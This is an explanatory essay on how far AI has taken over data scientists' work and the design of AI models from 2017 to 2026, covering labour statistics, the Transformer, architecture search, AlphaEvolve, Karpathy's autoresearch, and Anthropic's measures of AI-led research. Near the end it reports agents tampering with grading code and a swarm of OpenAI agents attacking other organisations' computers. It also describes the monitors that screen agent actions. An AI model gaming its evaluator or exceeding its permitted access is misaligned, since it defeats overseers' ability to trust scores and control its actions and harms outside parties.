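Burleigh notes that Microsoft placed data scientists among the occupations that generative AI affects most. Such rankings estimate how much of a job AI can do. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, exposure in this sense implies neither job losses nor productivity gains, partly because such measures treat the tasks in a job as independent of one another. In practice, one slow task can hold up the rest. If a lender needs three weeks to agree on what counts as a default, cutting the modelling from two days to two hours makes little difference to when the project finishes.

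In *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) said it was always possible that productivity gains from AI would outweigh continued demand for labour, but they saw "no clear evidence to support this conjecture". They wrote in February 2025, before AI agents could do most of the modelling in a Kaggle contest by themselves.

A job can also keep its title while its content changes. A data scientist who spent 2018 tuning models to predict lost customers might spend 2026 checking whether a language model summarises complaints correctly. The statistics would show one data scientist in both years, even though software had taken over most of their earlier work. This would support the claim that machines replace experts' tasks, although the expert would still be employed.

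### Where automation may have reduced demand

The strongest evidence that automation has already taken work from experts concerns routine modelling and the lowest-paid people who do it. One manager whom Wang and colleagues interviewed in 2019 doubted that anyone would keep paying data scientists to repeat the same steps. Real pay has since fallen by 5 to 8 percent at the 10th and 25th percentiles, and Indeed's figures show lower wages even though postings increased. Interview Query reports that entry-level roles are shrinking but gives no number. Beginners have usually learned by cleaning data and trying out standard models, and software can now do much of that work.

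The pay figures support only part of this argument. Pay at the 10th percentile fell sharply in real terms from 2021 to 2024, which suggests that many lower-paid people were still joining the profession. If employers had stopped hiring beginners, it would have risen as the lowest-paid people gradually disappeared from the count. In the year to May 2025, pay at the 10th percentile rose by 5.6 percent, while prices and pay at the 90th percentile each rose by 2.4 percent. That could be an early sign that employers were hiring fewer beginners, but it could equally mean that beginners were getting better offers. Telling which would require counts of data scientists by years of experience.

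Some employers probably managed with smaller teams. The supply chain manager in Xin and colleagues' study no longer needed several teams of consultants, and there must have been similar cases. But other employers added far more jobs than automation removed, at least until the spring of 2025. On the evidence so far, automation more likely slowed hiring for simple modelling work than reduced the number of experts.

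The official figures are too early to measure the effect of language-model agents. The latest employer survey was in May 2025, and its estimate includes answers from as far back as November 2022. Agents first won medals in more than half of MLE-bench's contests only in December 2025. The median voter in KDnuggets' 2017 poll expected demand for experts to start falling in 2025 or 2026. Employment was still growing in May 2025, and the bureau's count for May 2026 will probably not come out until the spring of 2027.

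## How the leading AI models were designed from 2017 to 2026

The people who design the most capable AI systems are a tiny fraction of the profession, so the models themselves are a better test of the claim that AI would design AI than employment statistics are. Until 2024, people devised the basic architecture of almost every leading language model, and automatic search contributed some of the parts. From 2025, AI took on a growing share of the work through language-model agents rather than automatic search.

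### The Transformer

Less than a month after Pichai told Google's developers that neural nets could design neural nets, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, wrote the paper.

At the time, most networks for language were recurrent, meaning that they read a text one word at a time. The Transformer drops recurrence and relies on attention, a calculation in which each word draws information from the others:

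output for word i = Σ aᵢⱼ × vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ·k / √d)

The network computes three lists of numbers for every word: a query q (used to search for relevant words), a key k (compared with the queries) and a value v (the information the word passes on). The number d is the length of a key. The better word i's query matches word j's key, the larger the share aᵢⱼ of word j's value in word i's output. In "The vase fell off the shelf because it was top-heavy", the word "it" might give a share of 0.7 to "vase", 0.1 to "shelf" and 0.2 to everything else, so its output would consist mostly of information about the vase. A graphics processor can do this for all the words of a training text at once, whereas a recurrent network has to process them one after another.

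On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the Transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. That was more than two points above the best earlier systems, and the Transformer took much less time to train.

The Transformer's inventors also used trial and error. A note in their paper credits one of them, Niki Parmar, with building and testing countless variants. But they were free to drop the assumption that a language network needs recurrence. The controller in Zoph and Le's 2016 search could choose only among recurrent cells, so no amount of extra computation would have led it to the Transformer.

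Google at first gave AutoML more prominence than the Transformer. In its review of Google Brain's research in 2017, Google put AutoML first and called it a "fundamental capability" that truly intelligent systems would need. Attention appeared later in the review, in a long list of new algorithms.

Other researchers took up the Transformer quickly. *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) already described it as the leading approach to many language tasks. Google built its language model BERT on it, and the T in OpenAI's GPT stands for "transformer". In 2025 Bill Coughran, a former Google executive, told Jeff Dean that Google had introduced much of the technology the AI industry uses, and named only transformers as an example, according to the transcript in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*.

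Less is publicly known about the design of leading models after 2022. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI confirmed that the model was a Transformer but gave no further details of its architecture. Models such as Meta's Llama 3 (2024) are easier to check, because a company that releases a model for others to run has to reveal its architecture. Llama 3 is a Transformer with several refinements. Researchers had worked out most of them by hand, but one has a more complicated history.

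### Searched designs that came into use

Automatic search had its clearest successes with images. In *EfficientNet*, Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le (2019) used a search to find a very good small network, which classified 77.1 percent of ImageNet's test pictures correctly. They then enlarged it using a rule they had devised themselves, which increases the number of layers, the width of each layer and the size of the pictures together, in fixed proportions. This added about seven points, bringing the largest version to 84.3 percent, about as accurate as the best earlier network, which was 8.4 times as large.

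EfficientNet soon became a standard choice. For example, the winners of a 2020 Kaggle contest on detecting skin cancer relied mainly on EfficientNets. They could adapt networks that Google had already trained, an approach Rachel Thomas had recommended two years earlier.

MobileNetV3, a family of networks for phones, also combined search with manual work. In *Searching for MobileNetV3*, Howard, Sandler and colleagues (2019) used one program to search for the overall structure and another to trim the layers, with speed on a real phone as part of the score. They then redesigned the slow first and last layers by hand. The larger version scored 75.2 percent on ImageNet, against 72.0 percent for its predecessor, and ran faster. In 2020 Google used the smaller version in its video-call service, Google Meet, to separate people from the backgrounds they wanted to blur. This is good evidence that people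 adopted designs found by search, since a slow or inaccurate network would have spoiled the calls.

Le had predicted in November 2018 that within a couple of years software would generate the best networks for computer vision and people would no longer design them by hand. The first part of his prediction nearly came true. In October 2020 Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues reported in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* that their new network scored 88.55 percent on ImageNet, against 88.4 to 88.5 percent for the best EfficientNet. But the second part was wrong, because people had designed the new network, which cut each picture into small squares and fed them to a Transformer as if they were words.

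Search had less influence on language models. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) started an evolutionary search from the hand-designed Transformer and found a version that translated slightly better, with the largest gains in small models. Google used this version in 2020 for Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights and one of the most capable of its time, but returned to a more conventional Transformer for Meena's successor, LaMDA.

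*Primer* (So et al., 2021) describes a second search, which produced simpler changes. One was to the activation function, a small calculation that a network applies to each number between layers. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The search found that it helped to square the result, so that 3 becomes 9 and −3 still becomes 0. This change is easy to adopt because it takes one line of code. The chip company NVIDIA used squared ReLU in its 340-billion-weight Nemotron-4 language model (2024).

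The searched component with the widest use also has the weakest claim to being a machine's discovery. In October 2017 Ramachandran, Zoph and Le published *Searching for Activation Functions*, in which a program combined simple operations and tested the results. They called the best one Swish. In its simplest form it is

Swish(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

which turns 2 into about 1.76 and −2 into about −0.24. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had already described this function in 2016, and Stefan Elfwing and colleagues had proposed it by hand in early 2017 under the name SiLU. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, built Swish into a larger component called SwiGLU, which multiplies the function's output by a second set of numbers. Google's PaLM, Meta's Llama models and many others use SwiGLU. Meta's published code for Llama calls the function "silu", the name from the hand-made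 version.

The search for Swish still had some value, because it compared many functions and drew attention to a good one that few people were using. But the function would probably have ended up in language models without the search. Shazeer had no theory of why SwiGLU worked either, and attributed its success to "divine benevolence".

Lion, from 2023, has a better claim to originality. It is an optimiser, the rule that decides how far to move each weight during training. Chen, Liang and colleagues, in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, evolved programs much as AutoML-Zero had done and then simplified the winner by hand. Leaving aside a term that keeps the weights small, Lion works like this:

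change in weight = −step size × sign(0.9 × momentum + 0.1 × gradient)

Every weight moves by the same distance, and only the direction depends on the data. The program stores one extra number for each weight (the momentum), whereas Adam, the usual hand-designed optimiser, stores two. Training a model with seven billion weights therefore requires storing seven billion fewer numbers.

Chen and colleagues reported that Google used Lion in the system that predicts which search advertisements people will click on. The company MosaicML used it to train its language model MPT-7B in 2023. Most developers of large language models still used a version of Adam. The Chinese company Moonshot instead trained Kimi K2 in 2025 with an optimizer based on Muon, which people had designed.

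Cost is probably the main reason that designs found by automated search did not take over. Training one large language model can cost many millions of dollars, so researchers search among small models and hope that the best one still leads at full size, which it often doesn't. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested dozens of proposed changes, including the Evolved Transformer, and found that most made no meaningful difference. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had found, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), that performance depends strongly on a model's size, data and computation and only weakly on its shape. A company with more money could therefore expect a more reliable gain from training a bigger Transformer than from searching for a new architecture.

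### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced a system in which language models propose changes to computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described it in *AlphaEvolve*. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares its method to natural selection, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the steps:

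1. A programmer writes instructions for the task and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that gives any program a score.
2. The system picks some of the programs it has collected so far and asks a language model to modify them.
3. It compiles and runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
4. The best correct programs join the collection. The system also keeps some variety, for instance in length, so that it does not get stuck on one idea.

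AutoML-Zero had worked in a similar way, but it changed programs at random and had to try trillions of them, nearly all useless. A language model was trained on a great deal of code and can make changes that a programmer might make. Each attempt takes far more computation, but far fewer attempts are useless. Zoph and Le had supplied human knowledge through a list of permitted layers, whereas now it comes largely from the language model's training text.

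Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, its family of language models. Training involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which a program has to split into tiles that fit into a chip's fast memory. Engineers had written rules for choosing the tile size. AlphaEvolve found rules that made the multiplication 23 percent faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, so the multiplication must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. Novikov and colleagues also reported that such work now took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineers' time.

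A run of 100 days would finish one day sooner, which is worth a lot of money at Google's scale. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, AI had begun to speed up the training of its own successors. The newspapers of 2017 had described such a loop before it existed. But AlphaEvolve made Gemini cheaper to train without changing its architecture, so this result is evidence that AI can help build AI, not evidence that it can design a better model.

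*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists other uses, such as scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits. A program can compute a score for each of them. People still have a lot to do where the right score is less obvious. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on the use of AlphaEvolve in mathematics, found that specialists spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions.

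### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea on a single graphics processor with autoresearch, a program that gives an agent a small language model to improve. A person writes the instructions in ordinary English. The agent may rewrite the file that contains the network, the optimiser and the training procedure, but not the file that prepares the data and measures the result.

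The agent edits the code, trains the model for five minutes and checks how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the change if the score has improved and otherwise restores the previous version. It then tries another change, running about 12 experiments an hour while its owner sleeps.

Karpathy left an agent working for about two days on nanochat, a small language model he had written and tuned by hand. The agent tried about 700 changes, and about 20 of them helped. He then applied these to a model with twice as many layers. The time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 11 percent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Testing the changes on a larger model matters because a few of 700 changes tried on the same test data will look good by luck.

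Some of the improvements corrected oversights. For example, Karpathy had left out a multiplier, so attention was spread too evenly over the words. The agent also adjusted optimiser settings. Karpathy did not consider any of this groundbreaking research, but it was the kind of work he had done by hand for many years.

Autoresearch comes close to what Dean meant in 2018 by getting the human out of the loop. Unlike Google's controller, the agent could change almost anything in the training code, and it made 700 attempts, compared with 12,800 in Zoph and Le's image search. The comparison is loose, because Karpathy's agent made small improvements to a well-tuned Transformer, while the controller had to assemble a network from separate layers. Nanochat already contained the squared ReLU that an automatic search had found for Primer.

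### Dean's virtual engineer

In May 2025, Dean made a new forecast, this time with a timeframe. An audience member at Sequoia Capital's event asked how soon an AI could work around the clock at the level of a junior engineer, and he answered that it was "probably possible in the next year-ish". He said that besides writing code, such an AI would need to run tests, find out why a program was slow and use the tools that human engineers use. He expected it to learn much of this by reading documentation and trying things out.

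The best evidence on what happened comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures the length of the programming tasks AI models can complete, based on how long a human programmer would need. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's estimate was 3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Each model succeeds about half the time at tasks of its estimated length, so an employer could not give a model a 12-hour job without checking the result.

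METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that recent models made software developers faster, whereas the models of early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down. METR struggled to measure the gain because some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, when they expected AI to speed up the work, so the true gain was probably larger than the gain in the raw data.

By the spring of 2026, agents were also doing the other tasks on Dean's list. The Decoder reports that in April Claude delivered more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that made one kind of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic judged Claude's code about as good as its employees' code, after finding it somewhat worse in late 2025.

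Dean never defined a junior engineer, but his forecast was about right by his own description of the work. He was less sure how people would cope with managing 50 "virtual interns", who would sometimes need to ask which way to go. He said this was "going to be complicated".

### How much of the laboratories' work AI does

The best-known figures are for code. In April 2026, Google's Sundar Pichai said that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. He said engineers approved the code. Anthropic's share is 80 percent in TNW's headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and more than 90 percent in The Decoder's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI produces most of the code at the major AI companies.

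These percentages make AI's contribution look larger than it is. If a researcher spends 30 percent of the week writing code and AI takes over 80 percent of that, the researcher saves at most 24 percent of the week, and less if the AI's code has to be checked. Anthropic also pointed to METR's finding that developers tend to overestimate how much AI raises their productivity.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to track how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement, through assistance, collaboration and AI-led work, to AI working entirely alone. A task counts as AI-led if Claude can do most of it from a general instruction while people only supervise.

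By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026 and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. It did none of the work fully autonomously. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that the AI-led share was 1 percent in March and that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August.

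The method has an obvious weakness, because an AI system rated AI's contribution at a company that sells AI. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages in July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. The 26 percent figure also doesn't necessarily correspond to 26 percent of the hours people used to work, or of the most important decisions. But the rise from about 1 percent is too large for a small bias in the ratings to explain, provided Anthropic used the same method throughout.

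METR provided an outside check in November. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *Research group* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Altoona Mirror, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the acceleration came from AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration. By that estimate, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of twice.

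These estimates are uncertain. Lorica reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers can't check it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress attracts investors, though METR had no such interest.

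Still, the finding surprised some people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.) Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's measure and projected nearly full automation by the end of 2027. That is a long way to extend a trend of about half a year, and the last tasks to automate may well be the hardest.

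### A waiting period for new models

In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He called for companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities. Amodei described the rule as an experiment. It doesn't stop researchers from using the previous model during those two weeks.

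Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach dangerous capabilities once self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits total 84 days. The value of that delay depends on what researchers could learn during it, but it is short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

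The waiting period, though short, is relevant to the claim that AI would design AI. A company would have little reason to keep a new model out of its research for two weeks unless it expected the model to contribute a good deal. Nobody in 2017 thought of keeping Google's controller out of the next research project, because it could only propose layers.

The most recent statement is from December 4, 2026, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported how well Anthropic's models predict text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to similar figures from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki had suggested that laboratories use such measures to set common limits, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic must avoid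 recursive self-improvement "without human oversight". Both men were discussing how to prevent a fully automatic process, which implies that people still took part in AI development.

### Architecture search and agents compared

The table compares the two routes and splits the second into systems that optimize a single score (AlphaEvolve and autoresearch) and the general agents used inside Anthropic.

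| | Architecture search, 2016–2019 | AlphaEvolve and autoresearch | Agents at Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the search space | Researchers list the permitted layers and operations | A person chooses the program to improve, and the model can rewrite it freely | Staff set the task and the permissions |
| Who judges success | A test score that researchers chose | An evaluator that a person wrote or approved | Tests, other AI systems and staff |
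| How much of an expert's work it covers | Choosing the architecture | Coding and running experiments toward one goal | Some part in over 90 percent of the work measured, leading 26 percent |
| What people still decide | Data, options, reward, final size of the network | The goal, the score and whether to use the result | Research goals, what to approve and how fast to proceed |

The search space has changed the most. An agent can write any program, so in principle it could have dropped recurrence, as the Transformer's inventors did. It is harder to say whether an agent would have had that idea in 2017 from what researchers had written by then. Autoresearch mostly found mistakes and better settings, and AlphaEvolve gave Gemini a faster way to do the same calculation, neither of which is a new architecture. Because the leading companies keep their designs secret, outsiders can't tell whether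 agents have already made larger changes to recent models.

Agents have also made it harder to judge success. Google's controller could raise its reward only by proposing a better network, but an agent that can write and run code may be able to raise its score by tampering with the test. Karpathy's agent is therefore not allowed to edit the file that measures the result. Amodei's September essay reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations' computers and tried to hack into the program that was grading them.

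AI now also does part of the checking. At Anthropic, software screens every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. According to IT之家, other software examines finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week for closer review, about 50 of which reach a person. The Decoder reports that an automatic reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past failures of Anthropic's chatbot.

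Agents do far more of an expert's work than architecture search did, including reading earlier papers and finding out why a run failed. They can also set up many ordinary learning problems from a description of a sentence or two, so Negrinho's objection that setting up a problem always takes an expert is now much weaker for single experiments.

People still choose what to work on. The State of AI, a website, reports that Anthropic identified choosing goals as the area where Claude still fell substantially short, with people directing and reviewing its work. TNW writes that Anthropic also considered it possible that AI systems would design their own successors, and admitted that it had no good intuitions about what that would be like.
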